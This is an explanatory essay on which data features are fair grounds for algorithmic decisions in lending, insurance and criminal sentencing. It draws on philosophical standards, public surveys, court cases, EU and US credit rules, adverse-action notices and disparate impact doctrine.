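Relevance is the most common standard. Rent payments in lending and past accidents in car insurance easily meet it. It is harder to apply to a mistyped e-mail address, which was a warning sign of unpaid bills at the German furniture shop. If "relevant" means that a feature predicts the outcome, the typing error qualifies, along with every other predictor a model finds. Kiviat quotes the head of a company that lends on unconventional data, who took this view when he said that "all data is credit data". If "relevant" means that people can see the connection, the typing error does not qualify, although carelessness might explain both the error and the unpaid bill.

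Under a standard of control, a feature's admissibility depends on whether people can change it by their own choices. This explains why a defendant should not suffer for a parent's arrest, which the COMPAS questionnaire covers. But it does not explain why a licensing office has to consider drivers' eyesight, which they cannot choose, or why a lender may not hold religion against adults, who can change it. The legal scholar Barbara Underwood addressed part of this problem in 1979. She argued that respect for autonomy counts against using both features that people cannot control and behavior that they generally regard as private, as Jorgensen (2021) recounts in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*.

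Privacy is a good reason to object to another COMPAS question, which asks whether a person used hard drugs as a juvenile. It is not a reason to object to the use of sex or skin color, which strangers can usually see. It also counts against using credit histories, which are at least as private as most shopping, though borrowers expect lenders to read them. Kiviat separates privacy from fairness with the example of people who don't care who knows about their divorce but would think it unfair for a company to charge them more because of it.

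A causal standard admits only features that help cause the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose training data include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. A model might then give the next Jamila a lower score, although her name has no effect on whether she repays. The causal standard rules this out. Taken strictly, it also rules out using past accidents to predict future ones, because last year's crash does not cause next year's, and both result from how the person drives. And it admits the violence of Amy's partner, which raises her risk of dying.

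The remaining standard is a fair chance to avoid the burden. Some car insurers track how hard customers brake. If they tell their customers, drivers can avoid the extra charge by driving more gently, which also makes them safer. CompuCredit's scoring shows the standard's weakness. If the company had announced that visits to marriage counselors could lower a credit limit, customers could have kept their limits by staying away from counselors, but the warning would arguably have made the policy worse.

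### A fair share of the law's burdens

American judges often invoke a right to be treated as an individual, and Jorgensen combines several of these standards in her account of it. She doubts that it is a right to personalized treatment, because a risk score based on many features is more personalized than a broad sentencing category. She also considers a right to be presumed law-abiding. That right would protect people from police suspicion, but it lapses once a court convicts them, so it would not limit the use of risk scores in sentencing or parole.

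In her view, the right is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and good average results are not enough. Crimes by some members of a group do not weaken the claims of the others. A fall in crime therefore cannot justify placing much heavier burdens on people who did nothing to bring them on and who get nothing comparable in return. Like Scanlon, she denies that many small benefits can outweigh one person's serious loss.

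Jorgensen derives three conditions for using a feature to predict crime:

1. People must be able to control the feature deliberately, and those who obey the law must have a real chance of avoiding it.
2. The public must know that the state uses the feature, clearly enough to act on that knowledge and to criticize the policy.
3. If some extra burdens are unavoidable, the people who bear them must themselves gain more from the policy than they lose.

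These conditions rule out age, sex and race, which nobody can avoid. They also rule out ZIP code, income, education, earlier contact with the police and the arrest records of acquaintances, because using these would further burden people who are already unfairly disadvantaged. Jorgensen rejects cash bail on the same grounds, even where no algorithm is involved, because a typical payment of $10,000 equals about eight months' income for the typical person in jail who cannot pay it. She is also wary of using scores only to shorten sentences or waive bail, since the leniency would go mostly to people without these disadvantages.

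Police might object that publishing the features would help criminals evade the system. Jorgensen answers that this is a problem only if the feature is loosely tied to crime, people can easily change it, and changing it doesn't affect their criminal activity. By contrast, students who study only to raise their law-school admission scores also get better at the reasoning that law school requires. Similarly, if police treat large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertilizer as a warning sign, a would-be bomber who avoids the purchase also has a harder time making a bomb. She thinks the state can rarely justify secretly penalizing a feature that is only loosely tied to crime.

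Jorgensen also answers the objection that accurate models are too complex to explain, arguing that complexity adds little accuracy in this field. COMPAS uses many inputs and is right about 68% of the time. A formula with seven features did about as well, and by her account a rule based only on age and past convictions did better. This is a good argument for transparency, but the rule based on age and past convictions would itself be impermissible, because age fails her own test of control. She accepts that it is unclear whether tools limited to permissible features would predict well enough to justify their use.

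Jorgensen sees more promise in predicting financial fraud and wage theft. These crimes have more victims per offense and are easier to predict. The people who would face extra scrutiny are mostly well off, so an unjustified investigation harms them less than an arrest harms a poor suspect.

Her conditions apply to criminal law, although she allows that the same interest may matter in other dealings. Lenders could hardly meet the first condition, since many borrowers cannot easily raise their income, but the concern behind it also applies to lending. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes what Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness", which arises because disadvantaged people have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A poor applicant who would certainly repay may have no way to distinguish herself from those who would not.

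### What people accept when asked

Several researchers have asked the public which features they find fair. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans in autumn 2017. They were 196 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 380 people from a sample designed to resemble the US population. Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. The ten did not include race or sex.

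| Information used (Mechanical Turk sample) | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighborhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
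| Education and behavior at school | 21% | 71% |

Respondents came close to agreeing on only two features. The larger sample ranked the features in a similar order but agreed even less. Majorities rejected neighborhood, education and friends' arrests, as Jorgensen does. But 62% accepted information about jobs and housing, which she would regard largely as a measure of disadvantage.

The researchers also asked respondents to rate each feature on eight properties: whether it is reliable, relevant, private or a result of choice, whether it could cause the person to break bail, whether using it could start a vicious cycle or harm legally protected groups, and whether membership in such a group could cause it. A simple statistical model using only these ratings predicted whether a respondent would call a feature fair, with 88% accuracy in the Mechanical Turk sample and 87% in the other.

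Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point on the relevance scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47. That would raise an even chance to about 71%. The multiplier was 1.29 for causing the outcome, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for choice. Privacy and vicious cycles lowered the odds slightly, with multipliers of 0.95 and 0.84. The two properties linked to discrimination made no significant difference, though that might change if the list included race.

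Because one formula fitted most respondents, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason in similar ways but disagree about the facts, especially about causes. For example, respondents disagreed about whether a given feature could lead a person to break bail. If that conclusion is right, better evidence could settle some apparently moral disputes. But the same people rated both the features' properties and their fairness, and someone who dislikes a feature may be quicker to call it irrelevant. The researchers found that people rated the properties much the same way when nobody asked them about fairness, so the fairness question did not distort the ratings. That finding does not show whether people judge relevance first and fairness second.

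In February 2019, Kiviat asked a representative sample of 1,095 US adults to rate 16 types of data for each of two industries, car insurance and lending. She told them that the insurer would charge more to people it expected to file a claim, or might refuse to insure them. She also told them that statistical analysis had shown every type of data to be predictive, so the survey comes close to testing whether accuracy is enough to make data acceptable to people.

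Three-quarters of respondents accepted an insurer's use of speeding tickets, but only 33% accepted a lender's. The pattern was reversed for credit reports and scores, which 68% accepted in lending and 36% in insurance. Lenders' use of the number of addresses a person had lived at in five years was called fair by 36% and unfair by 37%. Grocery purchases, web browsing and social media activity ranked lowest, along with race and sex, even though people choose what they buy and post. Like the small effect of choice in the bail survey, these results are evidence that most people do not judge a ground by whether the person can control it.

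Respondents who accepted a feature mostly explained in writing that they could understand its connection to the outcome, such as that someone who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan. Few relied on the statistics. Those who objected often said that the data grouped different kinds of people together. Half accepted insurers' tracking of hard braking and sharp turns, but only about 30% accepted tracking of when people drive, because people drive late at night for many reasons. "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer," one respondent wrote.

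Kiviat infers that people object to groups that mix people who deserve different treatment, rather than to grouping itself. This fits poorly with the theory that group statistics can never justify a judgment about a person. It is closer to Johnson's complaint that American Express had compared him with the wrong customers.

### When the answers change

Whether people object to a feature may depend on what they know about its effects. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues surveyed 200 Mechanical Turk workers about each of two sets of police and court data. Workers said whether using each feature was fair, whether it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made one group, such as African Americans, more likely to be wrongly marked as high-risk. More workers accepted a feature if it improved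 accuracy, and far fewer did if it widened the gap in these errors between groups. Very liberal workers were less accepting than very conservative ones, and their acceptance fell further when they considered the gap.

The rise in acceptance does not necessarily show that people treat no feature as excluded in Raz's sense. Some workers may have objected at first because they thought the feature was useless, and the question about accuracy removed that objection. Those who still objected had a complaint that accuracy cannot answer. The researchers also discarded the answers of fewer than 5% of workers because their responses looked anomalous, including any who called a feature fair at first but unfair if it improved accuracy, which may slightly exaggerate the rise.

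Other studies confirm that the kind of information matters. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, covers experiments in which people who saw a list of the features and their influence felt they understood the system better and rated it as fairer. Ratings fell when an explanation helped people see that results were uneven. A company could therefore influence whether customers accepted its grounds by choosing what to explain.

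Contractualists have a good reply, because Scanlon's test concerns informed agreement, and a person who changes her mind after learning more is doing what the test requires. The reply also commits contractualists to telling people about both the accuracy of predictions and their unequal effects.

A harder problem is how many grounds would remain if everyone had to accept them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured the fairness of a whole model by the share of workers who accepted every feature in it, so adding a feature can never raise the model's score. If 80% of people accept each of three features, and different people object to each, only 40% accept the model.

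The researchers trained all 512 models possible with nine features about defendants in Broward County. Including the number of past offenses made the models much more accurate, and almost everyone accepted its use. Age gave another sharp gain in accuracy, but including it required the researchers to tolerate objections from up to 55% of workers and drop features they had already chosen. In both datasets, the models that workers found most acceptable also had smaller gaps in error rates between white and nonwhite people. The researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because it depended on the accepted features having little connection with race.

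Even if everyone agreed on which features a model may use, the model might rely on one of them, such as income, much more heavily for one group than for another. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes comparing each feature's influence across groups, so that people could judge the decision process as well as its inputs.

### Rejecting and reasonably rejecting

People have a motive to accept features that help them and reject features that hurt them. A driver with three crashes, for example, will probably oppose the use of accident records. If everyone had a veto, no feature would be allowed. Scanlon avoids this problem by asking what reasons anyone in a given position would have. The driver with three crashes has a reason to want lower premiums, but so does everyone else. The night-shift worker has a better reason to object, because the insurer treats her necessary trips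 to work as a sign of recklessness.

People can also accept a ground that is unfair to some of those judged. Kiviat notes that employers could once defend paying married men more by saying that the men had families to support. Many people surveyed at the time would presumably have called marital status a fair ground for setting wages, but unmarried women would still have had good reason to reject it. Surveys are more useful for learning people's reasons than for counting how many people accept a ground.

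This reply invites the charge that the theory is circular. If a ground is unacceptable because people could reasonably reject it, and their rejection is reasonable because the ground is unfair, the theory explains nothing. Contractualists answer that people's reasons for rejecting a ground come from their lives, and can explain why it is unfair without assuming that it is. Someone can object that a rule humiliates her, gives her no warning, or makes her give up something important to avoid a penalty. People still have to compare these reasons, however, and Binns starts from the premise that reasonable people will disagree about such comparisons.

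If people should be judged only on what they can control, insurers should not charge young drivers higher premiums, because nobody controls their age. But those premiums can still be acceptable to the people who pay them. A driver who pays more at 20 can expect to pay less at 50, so the burden evens out over a lifetime, as a surcharge on one race never would. Using age in bail decisions is much harder to defend, because a 20-year-old who loses his job while detained before trial gets nothing back when he is 50 and courts consider him a low risk.

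## Laws that forbid certain grounds and require reasons

Legislators have to act before everyone agrees on which grounds are acceptable. Some laws forbid decision-makers to use particular grounds, however accurate the resulting predictions. Others allow most grounds but require decision-makers to give reasons to anyone they refuse.

### Longer lives and larger contributions

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Retired men and women of the same age, salary and length of service received the same monthly pension, but the women would on average collect it for a few years longer. The department therefore required women to contribute 14.84% more from their pay than comparable men. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964,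 which bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Nobody in the case disputed that women as a class live longer than men, and Justice Stevens accepted this in his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. But Title VII protects "any individual", and many women die before the average man does. Such a woman took home less pay throughout her career and received no compensating benefit in retirement. Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify disqualifying a person to whom it does not apply.

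The department replied that under equal contributions, men would subsidize women. Suppose all employees earn the same and each man pays $100 a month, so each woman pays $114.84. A single rate that raised the same total would be $102.47, so each man would pay $2.47 more and each woman $12.37 less. Stevens did not deny the subsidy, but answered that group insurance always works this way, since healthy workers subsidize sick ones and unmarried workers subsidize the pensions of married ones. He said that only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another.

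Stevens's point about individuals does not by itself explain why Title VII covers sex but not smoking. A fund that charged nonsmokers more would also make some people pay for extra years they never lived to enjoy. His further reason for covering sex was that sorting employees by religion, race or sex tends to preserve traditional assumptions about those groups. People who see separate mortality tables for men and women may conclude that the difference is innate, although part of it may exist because men smoked more.

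The Court did not restrict insurers, and an employer could still make equal contributions for everyone and let each retiree buy the best pension on the open market, where a woman might get less per month for the same money. The Court narrowed this exception in *Arizona v. Norris* (opinions printed in Education Week, 1983), ruling that an employer may not arrange a choice of pensions that all pay women less.

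### Car insurance without sex

The European Union went further and applied the ban to insurers themselves. A 2004 law barred them from charging men and women different prices, but allowed member states an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012.

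The ruling had broad effects but a narrow legal basis. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits sex discrimination, and on the law's statement that equal treatment meant not using sex to set prices. An exception with no end date could defeat that aim forever. The judges did not find the statistics wrong, and they did not explain why insurers should ignore sex but may consider age. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised them, had offered a deeper reason, arguing that insurers used sex as a convenient substitute for things that affect risk more directly, such as smoking, diet and working conditions.

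Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, calls the judgment a sharp turn from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial findings support. The European insurers' federation objected that the price differences rested on solid evidence, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). The law firm CMS, in *Insurance*, expected women to pay more for car insurance and men to receive smaller annuities. The ban protects people from being priced by sex, even when such pricing would benefit them financially.

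Insurers could still use other features that differ between the sexes. In its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the European Commission allows a feature that is a risk factor in its own right, such as the size of a car's engine, even if more men drive powerful cars. It does not allow car insurers to use a driver's height or weight, which would mostly stand in for sex.

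Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, explain that under British law a business may not treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic, even if the difference in risk is real or its motives are good. British courts also apply the ban to features that correspond exactly to a protected characteristic. They have treated a rule based on state pension age as a rule based on sex, because men and women reached that age at different times. The ban resembles what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, since accuracy cannot outweigh it. But Parliament considered accuracy when it wrote the exceptions, which let lenders and insurers use age to price risk. Sargeant and Magnusson add that a British lender could legally refuse someone for owning an Android phone, because income and spending habits are not protected characteristics.

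### Genes and old illnesses

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. It also bars employers with at least 15 employees from using the information in hiring, firing and promotion. Genetic information includes the illnesses of relatives, so a health insurer may not charge a woman more because her mother had breast cancer. The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurers.

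Congress gave two main reasons for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. The first was a history of abuse, including state sterilization laws and the sickle-cell screening programs of the 1970s, which led to discrimination against Black Americans. The second was that fear of discrimination could keep people from taking genetic tests or joining medical research. The second reason would matter even to someone who cares only about accurate prediction, because if insurers could use test results, fewer people would get tested, and both insurers and doctors would have less information.

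Cancer survivors complain that insurers keep charging them for an illness they no longer have. Lenders often want a borrower to insure the loan, and survivors may face very high premiums decades after their treatment ended. The EU's new consumer credit law requires member states to set a period, at most 15 years from the end of treatment, after which insurers may no longer use a cancer diagnosis to price or refuse insurance linked to a loan. The rule applies even if the diagnosis still predicts a slightly higher risk.

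### Limits on a lender's data

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) also limits the information lenders may use to assess whether a person can repay a loan. Article 18 requires them to use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. They may not use the special categories of data that EU privacy law protects, such as health, genetic data, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. They also may not use social networks as a source or rely only on a person's credit history.

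The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) lists forbidden grounds and leaves lenders free to use nearly everything else, whereas under the Directive a lender has to show that a piece of information is the right kind. Purchases at the discount chain are a borderline case under the Directive. The hypothetical lender could argue that they qualify because they are expenses, and an applicant could answer that the lender doesn't need to know the shop once it knows how much she spends. National courts will have to decide such questions.

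The adopted text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on credit agreements* (2023) excludes loans secured on a home, although insurance matters most to many cancer survivors when they are buying a home. It covers "buy now, pay later" companies but not a shop that gives its own customers up to 50 days to pay, interest-free and without another lender. For certain large online sellers, the limit is 14 days. The German furniture shop that scored customers by their phones and e-mail addresses might be exempt, depending on its size and how long it gave them to pay.

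Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). On 1 October 2026 the European Commission gave Portugal and 15 other states that had missed the deadline two months to finish, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026). Austria had a new consumer credit act ready for the November date, according to the trade association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Paperjam's *Crédit au Luxembourg* describes a Luxembourg bill that would give qualifying cancer survivors a legal right to insurance. The delays matter because a directive binds governments, so where a state has not passed its law, a refused applicant generally cannot sue a private bank for breaking the Directive itself.

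### Why the lists differ

The same ground can be legal in one kind of decision and illegal in another, even within one country. These are the main federal rules in the United States.

| Ground | Insurance | Credit | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Barred in most health premiums; many states allow it for other policies | Barred | Barred, except for a few jobs that genuinely require one sex |
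| Age | Individual and small-group health plans may charge older adults up to three times as much | Allowed in statistically sound scoring, but not counted against people aged 62 or over | Barred against workers aged 40 or over, with exceptions |
| Genetic information | Barred in health insurance; no federal ban in life insurance | Not on ECOA's list, though other rules restrict medical information | Barred |

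Some of the differences have good explanations. A person who learns from a test that she will probably die young could buy a very large life insurance policy at the ordinary price, and if many people did so, the price would rise for everyone. Health insurers face less of this risk because people cannot choose a larger payout. People also need medical care however likely they are to fall ill. A gene that may cause illness in twenty years has little bearing on whether someone can do a job today. Age is easier to defend as a ground in lending than in hiring, because a lender can allow for youth by lending less, while an older worker who loses a job may never find another.

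History explains other differences. Congress first passed ECOA to stop widespread discrimination against women, and later added race, religion, age and the receipt of public assistance. The resulting list reflects the injustices that legislators had noticed by a certain date rather than a single theory of which grounds are unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius recommends rules for each sector instead of one law for all AI systems because different values are at stake in each. But a sector's rules can also be out of date, and they may leave out groups that have never had a lobby, such as people who retread their tires.

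### What a US lender must tell a person it refuses

For grounds that no list forbids, a refused applicant in the United States still has a right to reasons. Congress added this right to ECOA in 1976. It expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, that applicants would learn how to improve their chances, and that people could correct mistakes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, sets out the details in its Regulation B. For an ordinary consumer loan, the process is as follows:

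1. A lender takes an adverse action when it refuses an application, offers much worse terms than the person asked for and the person declines them, or closes or worsens an existing account. Kevin Johnson's lower credit limit counted. A change that affects nearly all accounts of the same kind does not.
2. The lender must notify the person within 30 days of receiving a completed application, or within 30 days of acting on an existing account.
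3. The adverse-action notice must either give the reasons or tell the person that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to answer.
4. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones. A lender may not write only that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a passing score. The CFPB's official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.
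5. If the lender used a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the credit bureau, disclose any score it used, and tell the person that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

US employers have no general duty to give reasons for rejecting an applicant. An employer that rejects someone because of a background report must give her a copy of it, but need not say which entry mattered.

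The CFPB applied the credit rules to AI in two circulars, which explain how it reads the law. Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, warned that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that an opaque model is no excuse. Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, told lenders not to tick the nearest box on the CFPB's sample checklist of common reasons when the real reason is something else. For example, if an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of spending data, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should describe the behavior.

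The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so either circular may no longer be in force. The duty itself comes from the statute and Regulation B. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that represents consumers, lists the notice rule among the parts left unchanged. Withdrawing the circulars would remove the agency's clear statement that complexity does not excuse a lender from the duty.

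### From a model to a list of reasons

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each feature, so the main reasons are easy to find. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each feature with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. The main reasons are the features on which she falls furthest below that average.

A complex model has no separate points to compare, because the effect of one feature can depend on another. Suppose that the hypothetical lender adds missed payments in the past year to its data on the discount chain. Its 1,000 applicants then divide as follows:

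| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Did not shop at the chain | 34 of 680 default (5%) | 36 of 200 default (18%) |
| Shopped at the chain | 12 of 80 default (15%) | 18 of 40 default (45%) |

The lender earns $10 on a good loan and loses $60 on a bad one, so it loses money on average when the risk of a bad loan is above one in seven, or about 14.3%. It therefore accepts only the 680 people with neither feature.

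A woman with both features has a risk of 45%. Lenders often use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the difference between an applicant's score and a comparison score among the features. The comparison here is an applicant with neither feature, whose risk is 5%, so there are 40 points to explain. Adding the chain first raises the risk by 10 points, to 15%, and the missed payment then adds 30. Adding the missed payment first raises the risk by 13 points, to 18%, and the chain then adds 27. Averaging the two orders gives 21.5 points to the missed payment and 18.5 to the chain. With hundreds of features, software has to estimate the averages, and researchers dispute how faithfully the results describe a model.

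The lender then has to put the numbers into words. If she applied on March 2, a notice that reached her by April 1 might read like this:

| Part of the notice | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | We have refused your application of March 2 for a loan. |
| Main reasons | You missed a payment on another loan in the past year. You recently bought something at (name of the chain). |
| Source | We used a report from (name and address of the credit bureau). The bureau did not make this decision. You can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. |
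| Your rights | Federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because you receive public assistance or have used your rights under credit law. (Name and address of the agency that supervises the lender.) |

A real notice would also give the lender's address and any credit score it had used.

Suppose she checks the report and finds that the missed payment belongs to someone else with a similar name. The bureau removes it and she applies again. Her predicted risk falls from 45% to 15%, still just above the lender's limit. The lender refuses her again, and the new notice gives only one reason, the discount chain.

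### A true reason can still be a bad one

The notice now meets the legal requirements because its reason is specific, accurate and complete. Regulation B's commentary requires lenders to disclose the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she may not see what it has to do with credit. ECOA's list of prohibited grounds does not include where people shop, and a lender has no duty to choose a ground that the applicant would find relevant.

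She could claim that the chain is a proxy for race. But in July 2026 the CFPB removed claims based on effects alone from Regulation B, so under its reading of the law she would have to show that the lender chose the feature intending to favor or disadvantage a group. Her notice would not help her show that, because it describes one refusal and not how the model treats other people. The lender would have to do more to give her the due consideration that Grant, Behrends and Basl demand.

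### Scores in the Court of Justice

European privacy law also gives people a right to an explanation, and two judgments have settled who must provide it and in what form. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a computer alone may make a decision that seriously affects a person only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. The person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

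In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed the score and roughly how it was calculated but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would owe applicants no explanation, and the bank could not give them one.

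*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that the scoring company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that providing a mathematical formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

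This kind of explanation would give the woman more detail than the US notice about how her original refusal was decided. Her risk would have been 15% without the missed payment and 18% without the purchase, so neither change alone would have got her the loan. But the European explanation, like the American one, would not make her purchase at the discount chain a better reason for refusing her.

The Consumer Credit Directive also lets a person whom a lender has assessed automatically ask for an explanation, give her own view and request a human review of the decision. Under the preamble, a review need not lead to a loan. It may not change much, because reviewers often defer to computers. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites the concern that people may "rubber stamp" a decision that an algorithm has prepared, for lack of time, context or skill. But a reviewer in the EU can ask whether the information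 was necessary and proportionate, a question that a US lender does not have to answer.

### What people can do with a reason

Disclosure helps most when the facts are wrong. In a study that the FTC reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 Americans reviewed their credit reports with a trained coach. About 26% found an error worth disputing, 13% saw their score change after a dispute, and 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have given them cheaper credit. The study does not show how many people would dispute an error after receiving a notice, because the participants had expert help and had not just been refused a loan.

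Disclosure can also give people a chance to avoid the burden next time, which matters to Scanlon and Jorgensen. Someone who learns that a missed payment counted against her can set up automatic payments. If she learns that shopping at the chain counted against her, she could improve her score by shopping somewhere more expensive, but that would leave her with less money to repay the loan.

A lender embarrassed by the reason it gave may do more than the law requires. Kevin Johnson could take his complaint to television only because American Express's letter had mentioned shopping patterns, and the company then stopped using them. A lender that expects such publicity may avoid a feature altogether, and Congress hoped for a similar effect when it required reasons. However, Johnson's case is a single success, and it depended on a sympathetic customer with a nearly perfect record and a ground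 that sounded absurd on television. An applicant refused for a combination of twenty small features would have little to show a reporter, even if her objection to each were just as good.

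## Laws that judge a system by its effects

The woman refused by the hypothetical lender could ask who else it turns away, instead of disputing the ground for her own refusal. Suppose the discount chain's customers are mostly Black, so the lender refuses Black applicants far more often than white ones. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, also called the effects test, the lender would have to justify using the feature even if nobody there had considered race.

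### Why look at results

To enforce a ban on a ground, a regulator must be able to detect its use. That was feasible when a loan officer worked from ten facts about each applicant. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that it is not feasible when a model combines hundreds of features, because the permitted features together can carry much of the information in an excluded one. In simulations with records of mortgage applicants, she found that leaving out race, or features closely tied to it, did not reliably shrink the gaps between groups. The fallacy is to infer that a lender treats groups alike because its model had no data on group membership. Gillis proposes that regulators run each lender's pricing rule on the same set of borrowers and compare the prices that different groups would pay.

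Outsiders can judge a system by its effects without understanding the model or proving what its builders intended. A lender can fix a problem however it likes, instead of working through a list of banned features. A moral argument is that a pointless barrier does the same damage to the people it keeps out whether or not anyone meant it to, so it seems reasonable to ask whoever put it there to give a good reason for it.

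But the effects test protects people only as members of certain groups. If the discount chain drew its customers evenly from every race, sex and age, the refused woman would have no claim, however strange the lender's reason. The people who retread their tires would probably have no claim either.

### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company let Black workers at one of its North Carolina plants do only the worst-paid jobs. It then required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general aptitude tests for better jobs. In the state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees with neither a diploma nor a test score continued to do the better jobs well.

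In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". It ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate. The company may still have had a discriminatory motive. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel that tries to narrow disparate-impact liability, notes that Duke Power introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

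Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on people of a certain race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must show that the practice is "job related" for the position and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is another way of deciding that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

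For the first step, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978. If one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough by itself to establish disparate impact. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that they held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. The Court required them to identify the hiring practice that caused the imbalance.

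An employer also can't excuse a discriminatory step in its selection process by balancing its final selections. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the test had stopped them from competing. A fair-looking list of hires therefore doesn't excuse discriminatory sorting by an AI system earlier in the process.

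In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court extended the effects test to housing by five votes to four. It required the person suing to show that the policy caused the statistical gap, and it told courts to remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". The majority feared that firms would otherwise adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. Fear of a lawsuit had already led New Haven to throw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates did much better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

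### Is an accurate prediction a business necessity?

Duke Power lost because it had no evidence that a diploma made anyone better at the work. A company that uses machine learning usually has such evidence from the start, because it trained the model to predict something it cares about.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst conclude that disparate impact doctrine may do little against models that predict accurately. The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection support their reading. One way to justify a test under the guidelines is to show with data that it predicts important elements of work behavior, and a well-trained model comes with such data. An employer can therefore defend a model as accurate even when it relies on a real pattern produced by unfairness elsewhere in society. Barocas and Selbst trace much of the problem to the choice of outcome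 to predict and the records used for training. An employer that predicts supervisors' ratings, for example, has to defend those ratings, which may be biased against women.

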